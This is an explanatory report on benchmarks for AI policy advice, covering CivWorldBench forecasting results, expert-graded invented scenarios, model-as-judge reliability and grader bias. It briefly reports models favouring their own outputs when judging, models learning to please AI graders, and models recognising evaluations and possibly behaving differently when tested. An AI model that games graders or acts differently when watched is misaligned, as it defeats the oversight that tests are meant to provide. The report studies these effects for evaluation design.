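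The tasks have three levels. At the forecasting level, models predict eleven quantities, such as population and military units, and give probabilities for events such as the capture of a city. At the hidden-facts level, they rank the civilizations by how aggressive, expansionist, trade-minded or building-minded they are. The models also infer how often disasters strike and how many resources city growth and research require. The game records these settings, so the answers are checkable.

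The third level is intervention forecasting. The researchers edit a saved game in one of eleven ways, such as changing a civilization's treasury, destroying some of its cities, granting it a technology or making its leader more aggressive. They tell the model about the edit and ask it to forecast again. They also run the game forward from the same save with the edit, without it, and with a placebo edit of the same kind that should have little effect. For example, a real edit to a personality trait adds 90 points on a scale from 10 to 150, while the placebo adds 3. When the edit destroys cities, the real version removes large ones and the placebo removes small ones.

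Eleven models took the test. Most answered at all 1,900 decision points, but Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered at only 190, to save money. A twelfth entrant, which the researchers call the "expert", was GPT-5.6 Sol with a detailed manual on the game, calculation tools and room to keep working notes.

Forecasting was the models' strongest level. When forecasting quantities, the best model, GLM-5.3, had 37% less error than a simple trend forecast. Replaying games with different random numbers suggested that someone who knew the complete state of the world could reduce the error by about 68%. The models were much weaker on hidden facts. They put pairs of civilizations in the right order 50–56% of the time, against 50% for guessing. There was little evidence to work from in this task, however, since even a statistical method with privileged data got only 59% right. Identifying world rules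 is a fairer test of this weakness. The best models identified 50% of the rules, against 40% for always picking the most common answer, 70% for the expert and 93% for a method with privileged data.

### The right direction and the wrong size

The score for intervention forecasts, which Li and colleagues call Capture, compares predicted effects with real ones:

Capture = 1 − Σ|d̂ − d| / Σ|d|.

Here d is the real effect of an edit, the difference between the edited game and the unedited one, and d̂ is the difference between the model's forecasts for the two. The sums run over all the predictions for one kind of edit, and the final score is the average across kinds. If an edit reduces the total size of a civilization's cities by 10, predicting a fall of 10 scores 1, predicting no change scores 0, and predicting a fall of 25 scores 1 − 15/10 = −0.5. A forecast that gets the direction right but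 more than doubles the size of the effect therefore scores worse than a forecast of no effect.

Most models predicted the direction better than chance. Opus 5 was right 65% of the time and most of the others between 57% and 64%. Nemotron 3 Ultra was right only 43% of the time, but over a third of its answers were unreadable and counted as wrong. Of its readable predictions of a change, 64% had the right direction. Because the two copies of a game diverge partly by chance, Li and colleagues estimate that even a model that understood the game perfectly would get only about 71% of these directions right.

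Capture, which scores the predicted sizes of effects, was negative for all eleven models, from −0.08 for Opus 5 to −0.65 for gpt-oss-120b. When the models were given a single civilization's view of the world, Opus 5 reached +0.01, the only positive score by any model in any setting. Luck lowers the best attainable score to about 0.39, but it can't explain the negative scores, because a model could always have scored zero by predicting no effect. The scoring even favours models that predict an effect, because it leaves out every quantity that the edit did not change.

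Some predictions were too large and others too small. When Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, got the direction of an effect right, its typical prediction was about the right size, but the middle half of its predictions ranged from 58% to 250% of the real effect. Shrinking every prediction would improve the scores, since even replacing them all with zero would do so, but it would make the underestimates worse. A ministry could reasonably use such a model to predict whether a guarantee would slow the run and ignore its estimate of how much.

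The expert scored a Capture of +0.13, while the same model without help scored −0.60. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from missing knowledge or missing tools, though this comparison can't separate their effects. Knowledge alone did not clearly help when three models received a short note on how each edit works. In the standard worlds, one improved and two got worse, on only about 50 predictions each.

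When the models wrote a simulator of the game and ran it 50 times, only the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better. Its Capture rose from −0.53 to −0.24 on 30 decision points, while four weaker models all did worse. A ministry's adviser could also write a simulation of Monday's run, but would have to guess how holders react to a guarantee.

### Reactions to placebo edits

The models also changed their forecasts about as much for placebo edits as for real ones. A forecaster who understood the game would change its forecast a lot for a real edit and hardly at all for a placebo. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts moved by an average of 0.17 for both, in the test's standardised units. Kimi K3's moved by 0.18 for real edits and 0.16 for placebos, and Opus 5's by 0.07 and 0.06. The expert's shifts for placebos were about a seventh as large as its shifts for real edits. Opus 5's better Capture seems to come mainly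 from changing its forecasts less, since it was not much better than the other models at telling real edits from placebos.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to edits, but some of the movement may be random variation. A model forecasts the edited and unedited games in separate answers, and language models rarely give exactly the same numbers twice. That variation would look like a reaction to any edit, real or placebo. The researchers did not measure how much a model's forecast changes when it answers the same question again, so the share due to overreaction is unknown. The distinction matters little to someone asking for advice, because in both cases comparing a model's forecasts for two options is a poor way to judge how much the options differ.

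### Worlds with shifted rules

The 225 standard worlds share one set of game rules and one difficulty level. Li and colleagues made the other 250 to test whether scores hold up when the rules change. About half of these use different units, buildings and technologies, and 60 have civilizations playing in teams. Difficulty, map size and the hidden settings also vary. The table compares results on the two sets for five of the models and the expert. The last column gives the share of predictions that got the direction right but were more than twice the real size, out of all predictions that got the direction right.

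| Model | Direction right (standard → shifted) | Capture (standard → shifted) | More than double the real effect (standard → shifted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65% → 59% | −0.08 → −0.10 | 17% → 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% → 69% | −0.60 → −0.24 | 34% → 44% |
| Kimi K3 | 61% → 61% | −0.35 → −0.45 | 28% → 37% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57% → 55% | −0.25 → −0.33 | 22% → 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 64% → 59% | −0.58 → −0.69 | 35% → 43% |
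| Expert | 76% → 65% | +0.13 → +0.06 | 8% → 15% |

Nine of the eleven models got the direction right less often in the shifted worlds, though no drop exceeded six percentage points. Capture also fell for nine models, and overestimates became more common for all eleven. GPT-5.6 Sol was an exception on both direction and Capture, but its results and Opus 5's are based on only about 170 effects in each set, so changes of a few points in their direction scores could be due to chance.

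The shifted worlds were not harder in every way. Nine models became slightly better at ranking personalities, and some improved at forecasting quantities while others declined. Luck also plays a larger part in the shifted worlds, which lowers the best attainable Capture from 0.39 to about 0.30 and explains some of the decline.

The small drops are not evidence that models cope well with new structures, because the standard worlds were also fairly new to them. Nobody had trained the models specially on those worlds, whereas in the base-9 test models had seen vast amounts of ordinary arithmetic and almost none of the altered kind. Both sets of worlds are also still versions of Freeciv. The expert, whose manual contains detailed knowledge of the game, had a larger drop on direction than any of the models, although it too answered at only 190 decision points.

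### Testing the advice itself

CivWorldBench also directly tests whether advice helps. In the longer experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next played one civilization from turn 60 to turn 210 in 76 worlds. It played each world alone, with forecasts and advice from another copy of itself, and with forecasts and advice from Kimi K3. Its average final score was 157.5 alone, 164.0 with advice from its copy (95% interval for the gain over playing alone: −4.2 to 17.3) and 160.8 with advice from Kimi (−8.5 to 15.1). Neither kind of advice clearly helped, because both intervals include zero.

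A shorter experiment compared four models as advisers in 36 worlds. At one decision point in each world, the playing model wrote a plan, then produced five revised versions, one without advice and one after advice from each adviser. Li and colleagues ran every version four times for 20 turns. The table shows each adviser's results on the benchmark's three levels, as a percentage of the attainable range, and the change in game score relative to the plan revised without advice.

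| Adviser | Forecasting | Hidden facts | Interventions | Change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 36.6% | 2.8% | 26.7% | −0.66 | −2.70 to 1.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 19.7% | 37.7% | +1.28 | −0.47 to 3.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7% | 26.0% | 19.0% | +1.40 | −0.26 to 3.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24.1% | 12.3% | 19.7% | +0.19 | −1.38 to 1.69 |

Kimi K3 was the best forecaster of the four and gave the least useful advice. This pattern would matter a great deal if it held generally, because most tests of judgment measure forecasting, but all four intervals include zero. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi is 2.06 (interval −0.11 to 4.33). Only the difference between Opus 5 and Kimi, 1.94 (0.55 to 3.54), is clearly above zero, and it is one of several comparisons the researchers could have singled out.

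Li and colleagues suggest that advisers who are better at hidden facts and interventions tend to give more useful advice. The advisers' ranking on hidden facts exactly matches the ranking of their gains. Their ranking on interventions doesn't, since GPT-5.6 Sol gave the most useful advice but had the lowest percentage on that level. The researchers point to one part of the interventions level, predicting the direction of effects, where Sol and Opus 5 lead the other two. With four advisers, a measure unrelated to advice would match the ranking of gains one time in 24, and the chance that at least one of three such levels would match is about one in eight. The experiment justifies repeating the comparison with many more advisers, but it can't establish which skills make advice useful.

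The advice seemed to widen the choice of plans. The researchers picked the plan that did best in two of its four runs and checked it in the other two. Choosing from all six plans beat choosing from the player's own two by 2.36 points (0.80 to 4.19). The researchers did not have the player write four extra plans without advice, so part of this gain may come simply from having more plans to choose from. When they used an adviser's forecasts to pick the plan, none of the four advisers produced a clear gain. The models were better at suggesting plans than at judging which one would work, and a ministry with one weekend to decide could not use trial runs to choose between them.

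In one of two cases that the researchers picked out afterwards, the player was about to abandon two undefended cities because it had read "certain to fall if attacked" as "certain to fall". Opus 5 pointed out the error and recommended buying a defender for another threatened city. The revised plan finished 22 points ahead of the original and saved two more cities on average. But Opus 5's forecast for the original plan was far too high. It forecast a score of about 155, with a 10% chance of a score below 132, and the four runs ended between 83 and 111. The advice was useful because it corrected a mistake in reasoning, which no forecasting score would have measured.

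In the other case, GPT-5.6 Sol estimated a 7% risk of losing a city and recommended higher taxes and more defences. No city fell under any version of the plan, and the precautions lowered the score by 8 points. Li and colleagues count this as a failure. That may be too harsh, because if the risk was 7%, four runs without precautions would have about a 75% chance of losing no city.

### How well the game stands in for the world

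Li and colleagues compared the models' overall scores on CivWorldBench with their results on real forecasting leaderboards, including ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval. The correlations range from 0.79 to 0.95, but each is based on only four to six models. With four models, even a perfect correlation would not be statistically significant. Pooling the comparisons, which cover ten different models, gives a correlation of 0.73 (p = 0.009). Lee and colleagues found a weaker relationship for ForecastBench-Sim. Across 30 models, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions.

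Strong models also tend to do well on most tests, so such a correlation may reflect general ability rather than anything specific to the game. A general index of AI capability matched three of the four leaderboards more closely than CivWorldBench did, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 on the same models. CivWorldBench did better on the fourth, but only three models had both scores. The general index is therefore about as good a guide to which model will forecast real events best. The reason to use the benchmark is that it can measure things that tests on real events can't, above all the effects of actions.

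It is much less certain whether those measurements carry over to real decisions. The particular games are new, but Freeciv is open source and has been discussed in public for years, so its rules are probably in the models' training data. Merrill and colleagues list familiarity with the game among the factors that could affect their results. In one CivWorldBench experiment, giving Qwen3.8-Flash-Next a general introduction to the rules did not improve its forecasts, which is what one would expect if it had already learned them. Notes on three earlier games raised its skill on the quantities from 0.27 to 0.35.

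Freeciv's computer players also follow fixed programs. They don't become suspicious of a ministry's announcement and try to sell before their neighbours do, as people might. Li and colleagues say that their benchmark does not test transfer to human societies and that doing well on it does not validate policy recommendations for those societies.

### Forecasting the effects of real treatments

Randomised experiments also show what an action changes, because the groups they compare differ only by chance in everything except the action. Forecasts of an intervention's effects can therefore be checked against results from real people. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all of them randomised, and had the models forecast the effects. The results came out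 after the models' cutoffs. On 862 effects from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, against 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The models also gave wider ranges for effects that proved harder to predict.

These models clearly beat a guess of no effect, while the models in Freeciv did not. Newer models explain only part of the difference, because even the much older GPT-5.1 beat that guess on Vivalt's questions. The method probably matters more. Vivalt's models forecast the effect directly, while CivWorldBench subtracts one forecast from another and so counts any inconsistency between them as error. Economists' experiments also tend to resemble earlier ones, so a model trained on the literature can estimate roughly how large such effects usually are. That training would help much more with a new trial of cash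 transfers than with a guarantee for a foreign company's token.

In earlier work, a weaker model also predicted the direction of effects well but their size poorly, as in Freeciv. *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026) used GPT-4 to predict the effects in 70 American survey experiments. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, including in studies unpublished at the model's training cutoff, but systematically overestimated their size.

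A model may forecast an action's effect accurately while using little information about the action. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, tested this by hiding the drug in descriptions of clinical trials. Without knowing the treatment, Claude Sonnet 5 had 46% less error than always guessing the average effect, because the illness, the patients and the measure of success also help predict the result. Knowing the treatment raised this to 57%, removing about 20% of the remaining error (95% interval 8% to 31%). For two smaller models, knowing the treatment removed about 8% of the remaining error, and the true reduction could be zero.

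The 20% probably understates the model's knowledge of drugs, since a model could often guess the type of drug from the rest of the description. When Koyun swapped the treatment and comparison groups, Sonnet 5 reversed the sign of its prediction in 86% of cases, so it was using the treatment information. It may have relied partly on memory of published results. On 217 comparisons from trials completed after one smaller model's training cutoff, knowing the treatment removed 1% of the error, but the interval (−10% to 12%) is too wide to show whether memory contributed.

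The ministry could try Koyun's check on its own adviser by removing the guarantee from the question. If the forecast for Monday barely changes, the ministry can't use it to judge what the guarantee would do.

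## Invented policy problems graded by experts

Nobody can rerun the weekend of the token crisis, and no earlier experiment shows what a guarantee would do, so a tester who invents a problem like this has to ask specialists to judge the model's advice. Expert ratings can cover parts of advisory quality that forecasting tests leave out, such as finding options, checking whether the problem is framed well, and weighing competing aims. But these ratings are opinions, and their value depends on who gives them and how.

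Published studies in which specialists grade open-ended advice on a policy problem with a new structure are hard to find and may not exist. The nearest is probably the set of business problems in *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), but these come from real cases. In *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?* (2026), 27 people, mostly with backgrounds in economics or insurance, rated models' reasoning about who joins China's pension system, which already exists. Crisis exercises, in which officials act out an invented emergency, would be an obvious source of more novel problems.

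### Sets that measure leanings or comprehension

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the data company Scale AI built a large set of invented policy problems that does not grade advice. CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* describes 400 scenarios written by experts in international relations, with 100 each on escalating disputes, intervening abroad, cooperating with other states and choosing allies. Each scenario offers two or three responses, such as using force, threatening it or backing down. The scenarios first refer to "Actor A" and "Actor B", and the researchers then substitute real countries.

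Scale AI explains that foreign-policy problems often have no single correct answer, so the benchmark measures what a model tends to recommend. When the choice was whether to escalate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17% of the time and a Llama 3.1 model about 45%. The paper on the results, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, covers seven models, all now old. They often recommended less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

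Nobody can say whether 17% or 45% is the better score without knowing how often force was the right choice. Swapping countries changes only the name in the scenario, but different advice for different countries isn't always bias, because what a show of force would achieve depends on whose navy it is. A government could use these results to learn the model's leanings in advance, as it would with a human adviser, but not to find out whether the advice is good or whether the model would have thought of a better option than the ones supplied.

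A model's leanings can also change when it writes freely instead of choosing from a list. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared eleven models with people on scenarios about restricting rights. None of the models differed significantly from the people on a rating scale, but nine did in open-ended answers, where most of the eleven endorsed restrictions more often than the people did. The comparison used only four people and 20 scenarios, so the size of the gaps is uncertain. The result still suggests that multiple-choice answers may not match the advice an official would receive.

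Other question sets do have right answers. *PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PolicyBench, about 21,000 questions that test whether models can recall, understand and apply existing American and Chinese policies. GPT-4o scored 46% on recalling Chinese policies and 70% on applying them. This doesn't show that applying a policy is easier, because some application questions are open-ended and earn partial marks. More than a third of the questions are about articles or dates, and only 256, about 1%, present a scenario that calls for a decision. Even those require the model to apply a known policy, whereas the ministry has no policy for a failed token.

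### From a written scenario to a grade

For EuroExec, Arnal and colleagues recruited 47 professionals, who wrote 413 problems based on cases from their own work in finance, marketing, general business or product management in Europe. A typical problem is about 200 words long. It names a place, includes at least one source of friction and states a goal without suggesting any steps. The professional who writes the problem also writes a checklist of five to ten things a good answer would do. For a personnel decision in Germany, for example, a good answer might have to include consulting the works council.

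Three models then checked each problem. The first rejected problems that gave away their own checklists. The second answered each problem, and the third graded the answers. If the answers met more than 60% of the checklist on average, the author had to rewrite the problem, the checklist or both, which took about 30 attempts on average.

This makes the problems hard for a model but doesn't make them new, because a writer can assemble a scenario from familiar parts. The token crisis combines a bank run, a currency collapse and a payroll failure, and a model could write a respectable answer by repeating the usual advice on each. To check, a tester could ask specialists who did not write the scenario to name the closest precedents and write down the standard advice for them. If that advice would earn a high grade, the problem is not new enough for the test. The tester should then shift marks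 to how the parts interact, such as the problem that no central bank backs a foreign issuer.

Six models answered all the problems, without tools or web access. For 33 of the problems, the person who wrote the problem also wrote an answer. Arnal and colleagues removed the names and shuffled the answers, and two specialists in the field graded each one independently. The specialists checked each answer against the checklist, ranked it against the others, and gave it scores from 1 to 5 for subject knowledge, fit with local rules, reasoning, communication and practicality. An answer "solved" the problem if it averaged at least 3 on these scores and met at least 60% of the checklist. Grading six answers to one problem took about five hours.

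| Source of answers | Problems solved | Average mark (1–5) | Checklist met | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (33 problems) | 92.4% | 4.33 | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Fable 5 | 56.9% | 4.14 | 61.9% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 3.91 | 58.4% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 3.78 | 51.5% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 3.64 | 47.5% | 7.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 3.41 | 42.9% | 5.0% |
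| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 3.04 | 37.8% | 5.7% |

Arnal and colleagues conclude that leading models fall well short of professional standards. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) similarly reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for its employees. But EuroExec's comparison gives the humans an advantage. Each human answer came from the person who had written the problem and its checklist, so it is to be expected that these answers met 95% of the checklist. The writers also kept revising the problems until a model did badly, and no similar step removed problems that other professionals would find hard. On the general marks, which depend less on the checklist, the humans led Fable 5 by only 0.19 points, though on a smaller set of problems.

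The blind ranking is better evidence. The human answer came first in 49 of 66 rankings, two for each of the 33 problems. But the same graders also marked the answers against the author's checklist, which may have influenced their rankings. A fairer test would have other professionals answer the problems without seeing the checklists.

The filtering may also have affected the comparison between models. It kept only problems on which Claude Haiku 4.5's answers failed, so the remaining problems may be especially hard for Anthropic's models. One of these models, Fable 5, came first overall but second on the hardest problems.

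### Why an average can be stable when graders disagree

Two specialists who grade the same answers often disagree about which is better. Arnal and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the graders' overall rankings, τ was 0.34, which means that two graders agreed on about 67% of pairs, ignoring ties, compared with 50% by chance. When the rankings came from the checklist marks instead, τ was 0.43, or about 72% agreement.

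Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, found even less agreement. Sixteen practising managers graded a model's advice on ten invented business problems. They marked it from 1 to 5 on keeping to the constraints, justification, practicality and how far they agreed with the recommendation. The rank correlation between pairs of managers averaged only 0.158 and ranged from −0.24 to 0.88. Yet when the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the same advice, its marks had a correlation of 0.715 with the managers' average.

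These figures are compatible because averaging cancels out much of the disagreement. Think of each manager's mark as a part that all the managers share plus a personal part that reflects taste, mood or a misreading. If two managers' marks have a correlation of r, the shared part accounts for a fraction r of the variation in one manager's marks, and the personal part for 1 − r. Averaging the marks of k managers leaves the shared part intact and divides the variation from the personal parts by k. The shared fraction of the average, known as its reliability, is therefore

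r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.158 and k = 16, the formula gives about 0.75. This is the expected correlation between the panel's average grades and those of a second panel of 16 similar managers grading the same advice, even though two individual managers barely agree. The figure is approximate because the formula assumes that the personal parts are independent and was not designed for rank correlations.

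Ozturk Birim and colleagues compare the model's correlation of 0.715 with the 0.158 between individual managers. This overstates the model's advantage, because the model was compared with the managers' average, which is easier to match than one person's marks. By the same reasoning as above, one manager's marks should have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. The model still did clearly better than that, though on only ten problems. High marks could also explain the managers' low agreement. Their average mark was 4.58 out of 5, and when nearly every answer gets a 4 or a 5, small differences in taste are enough to change the order.

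A stable average can still be wrong, because the shared part includes the graders' common mistakes. If all 16 managers like a confident tone, averaging their marks preserves that preference, and adding a thousand more managers who share it would make the average very stable but no more accurate. Similarly, if the specialists who grade advice on the token crisis all learned that central banks should lend freely in a panic, a large panel of them would reliably reward that advice, even though it may not work for a foreign issuer.

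Graders seem to agree more when they look for something specific. Ozturk Birim and colleagues planted ambiguities in their problems, such as a vague goal or two conflicting instructions. Three management scholars looked for these in a sample of 15 problems and also classified the type of decision. On average, any two of them agreed 82% of the time. The slightly higher agreement on EuroExec's checklists fits this pattern. A tester can therefore ask graders whether the adviser noticed that the issuer is abroad, for example, instead of how insightful the advice is. However, the points that are easiest to check may not be the most important.

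Graders also use rating scales differently. In the human rights study, one person never chose "strongly endorse" and another chose it for 40% of scenarios. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem because graders only have to pick the better of two answers. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts use detailed rubrics to compare AI and human work this way on about 1,300 ordinary work tasks from 44 occupations, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). Comparison alone can't show that both answers are bad, so a test of crisis advice also needs a minimum standard.

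### Models as judges

EuroExec required more than 4,000 hours of expert time, so testers have a strong reason to grade with a model instead. The correlation of 0.715 suggests that a model can rank answers roughly as a panel would, but it doesn't show that the model can apply the panel's standards. Claude's average mark was 3.53, more than a point below the managers' 4.58, and only 57.5% of its marks were within a point of their average. If the pass mark were 4, much of the advice would get a different result from Claude than from the managers. Arnal and colleagues report that automatic measures also fell short on their problems, so a judge that works on one set may not work on another.

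Models also tend to favour their own work. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes a study in which models screened job applications. They consistently preferred résumés they had written to those by people or other models, even after the researchers controlled for quality. The reported bias ranged from 68% to 88% for major models. A model with this bias would be a poor judge of its own advice against a human specialist's.

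The usual precaution is to have a different model judge the answers. Ozturk Birim and colleagues used Claude to grade advice written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and PolicyBench averages the marks of two models picked at random from four. This reduces self-preference, but it can't remove biases that the models share. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, point out that if commercial models learned from similar data, a model judge may miss the failures most common among them. The best protection is to have people grade a random sample of the answers, including some that the model judge rated highly.

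Models may also learn what an AI grader rates highly. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi says that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing such answers, which may not be what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression, but the risk is real for any test whose grader resembles the one used in training.

### Polish, length and untested plans

Human graders can mistake good writing for good judgment. For *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) collected requests for advice from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. Without knowing who had written each reply, 161 raters preferred those by GPT-4o and GPT-5 to even the top-voted human replies. In a second experiment, a model edited the human replies. It was told to make small changes and keep the original message, but the average length rose from 113 words to 317.

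When 49 new raters judged which reply was best overall, the edited human replies came first, ahead of GPT-4o replies that a model had edited in the same way. Another version of the human replies, which a model had revised to address earlier raters' criticisms, came last. It stayed at about 120 words, while the first-place version was nearly three times as long. Length and content changed together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from length alone, but the result gives testers reason to worry that raters favor longer replies.

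The ranking also depended on the wording of the question. When raters considered which reply would do the most good over several months, the edited GPT-4o replies moved into first place. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) deals with this by having raters rank the advice twice, once by what the person would most want now and once by what would most help them make progress. The advice a frightened minister wants on Friday night might well differ from the advice that would look best a month later, and a single overall grade would hide the difference.

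Graders can also miss the guesswork in a detailed plan. In the managerial study, a model first gave advice on problems with three ambiguities each and then on versions that human experts had clarified. Its average mark for keeping to constraints rose from 3.15 to 4.53, but its marks for practicality did not change significantly. The plans looked about as practical when the model lacked facts it needed as when it had them. Claude gave these marks, but a busy official could easily make the same mistake. One remedy is to have graders list the facts a plan depends on and note whether the scenario supplies them.

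Experts may be especially easy to impress when nobody has tried the plan. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) took research problems from papers submitted to a 2026 conference after the tested models' cutoffs. Twenty AI researchers compared the models' solutions with human ones without knowing the source of either. They judged the models' solutions more likely to solve the problem in 73.5% of comparisons that had a winner, and more original in 65.2%. There was no significant difference in feasibility.

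The dates make it very unlikely that the models remembered the papers, so this is good evidence that models can write convincing solutions to new technical problems. It is weaker evidence that the solutions work, because nobody tried them, whereas the human solutions were extracts from papers about completed research. The models had also revised their drafts through several rounds of criticism, which probably made the drafts fit the stated problem better. In a larger set of problems graded by a model, they tended to fail when a solution needed an idea from a different field, and an adviser on the token crisis would need such ideas.

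Hiding the names removes only some of these effects. Kumar and colleagues' raters identified the models' replies as AI-written far more often than the human ones, so they could often guess the source. A tester can also set the same word limit and layout for everyone in advance. If every answer to the ministry's problem has to fit on one page, the adviser can't earn extra credit by listing more considerations and has to decide which ones matter.

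### When the rubric or the experts are out of their depth

Some rubrics reward the expected answer. Lucau and Voicu gave six models 15 Romanian bills and asked them to write the likely official justification for each. A model judge then scored how close each answer came to the real justification. The three best models averaged more than 4.6 out of 5. But on politically unusual bills, the models produced plausible but unfounded reasoning. The scoring suits a test of whether a model can reproduce official arguments, but it is flawed as a test of advice, because a model would lose marks for saying a bill was a mistake even if the model was right.

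In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026) had models write recommendations from the evidence in reports on care homes, fostering and child protection. Five subject experts marked whether each recommendation followed from the evidence and, separately, how well it matched the one in the original report. A recommendation can therefore score well on the first measure even if it differs from the official one. But these cases are also real, and most of the recommendations concern familiar kinds of administrative failure.

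A tester should fix the rubric before seeing any answers. Otherwise, graders who admire an answer may decide afterwards that its strong points were the ones that mattered. A fixed rubric for a new problem can't list options that nobody has thought of, but it can give credit for serving the ministry's stated aims, such as getting wages paid by Monday, whatever the method. It can also give credit for questioning the task itself.

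Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested that skill by planting a false premise. In one scenario, the leaders of a company with a product for global loneliness defined broad adoption as 100 users in the first month. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 Chat all accepted this absurdly low target and based their advice on it, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet challenged it. The study used only one scenario for each kind of flaw, which is too few to rank the models. The design is still worth copying because graders can agree beforehand on what the adviser should notice.

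The experts' lack of relevant experience is harder to deal with. Kumar and colleagues' raters were online workers who reported jobs such as teaching, human resources or fitness training, and the researchers concede that these raters may not technically be experts. In the pension study, nine of the 27 raters said they were very familiar with the system. Better recruitment would fix these cases, but nobody has experience of the token crisis. A central banker knows about runs and a payroll manager knows how wages reach workers, but neither has seen a run and a payroll failure happen together in this way.

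A tester can have each specialist grade the part they know and then give the best-rated answers to a second panel with different backgrounds. The second panel would look for ways the advice could fail, without knowing who wrote it or how the first panel graded it. A payments engineer might point out that no bank could process the guarantee before Tuesday. If the panels disagree about something important, the tester should publish the disagreement along with the average grade, since the disagreement may be the best available evidence that nobody knows the answer. The second panel can still miss a danger that no one has encountered before.

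### Scenarios that models have read or can recognise

An invented problem is no longer new to a model that has trained on it. Ozturk Birim and colleagues have published their scenarios, and PolicyBench is also public. This lets other researchers check the work, but later models may learn the problems and any answers or rubrics released with them. A high score could then come from memory, as it can on a question about a historical crisis.

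The best remedy is to keep most of the scenarios private, publish a few examples and replace the rest regularly. Outside researchers could inspect the private ones under an agreement not to release them. The scenarios can't be completely private, because a tester who uses a company's model has to send them to the company. The rubric can stay on the tester's own computers if people do the grading, but if a model from the same company does it, the company receives the rubric too. A tester can look for leaks by writing new scenarios of similar difficulty and checking whether models do worse on them than on the old ones.

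A model may also recognise that it is taking a test even if it has never seen the scenario. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this "evaluation awareness" than GPT-6 Astra, according to the OpenAI safety report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Thezvi adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without mentioning it. The finding comes from OpenAI's own evaluations, and it doesn't show how often models recognise invented policy problems or whether their advice changes when they do.

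There are good reasons to expect models to recognise invented problems as exams, however. The problems tend to arrive as a single tidy message that contains every relevant fact. One of Ozturk Birim and colleagues' scenarios describes an AI companion called Kai, lists three numbered actions and ends with a paragraph labelled as the task. A real official would be more likely to send a half-finished memo, two contradictory emails and a question that leaves out something important. A model that recognises an exam might be more careful than usual, or mention every consideration a grader could be looking for, in which case its score would reflect how it behaves in exams.

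Testers can make scenarios more realistic by building them from the kinds of documents officials use, and by checking whether people and other models can tell the scenarios apart from real requests. They can also give a model the same problem twice, once described as a test and once presented as an ordinary request, and have graders compare the advice without knowing which is which. A clear difference would show that the model's advice depends on whether it thinks it is being tested. Finding no difference would be less informative, because the model might have recognised the test both times.

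## Whether test scores predict the quality of advice

A finance ministry choosing between two AI advisers would want to know whether officials who follow the higher-scoring one end up better off. Good forecasting scores don't answer this question, which is one of criterion validity. CivWorldBench tested this in a computer game, where the best of four forecasters gave the least useful advice, though most of the differences could have been due to chance. For decisions outside games, the evidence comes from simple arithmetic, weather forecasting, the records of human forecasters and a few trials in which people used AI advice.

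### How a better forecaster can give worse advice

Suppose two advisers answer the same questions. Half the questions are about events that look like coin tosses, and nothing depends on the answers. The other half are about possible disasters, each with a true chance of 20%. Protection costs a client 1, and a disaster costs an unprotected client 10. A client who trusts an adviser's probability p expects to lose 10p without protection, so protection is worth buying if p is above 10%.

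Adviser A has a knack for the coin tosses, with an average Brier score of 0.15, but gives every disaster a probability of only 5%. A's expected score on the disasters is

0.2 × (0.05 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0)² = 0.1825.

Adviser B can do no better than 50% on the coin tosses but correctly gives every disaster 20%, for an expected score of 0.16.

| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score on coin tosses | 0.15 | 0.25 |
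| Expected Brier score on disasters | 0.1825 | 0.16 |
| Average Brier score | 0.166 | 0.205 |
| What clients do about disasters | Skip protection | Buy protection |
| Average loss per possible disaster | 2 | 1 |

A has a clearly better Brier score even though its clients lose twice as much, because its advantage of 0.10 on questions that don't matter outweighs its disadvantage of 0.0225 on questions that do.

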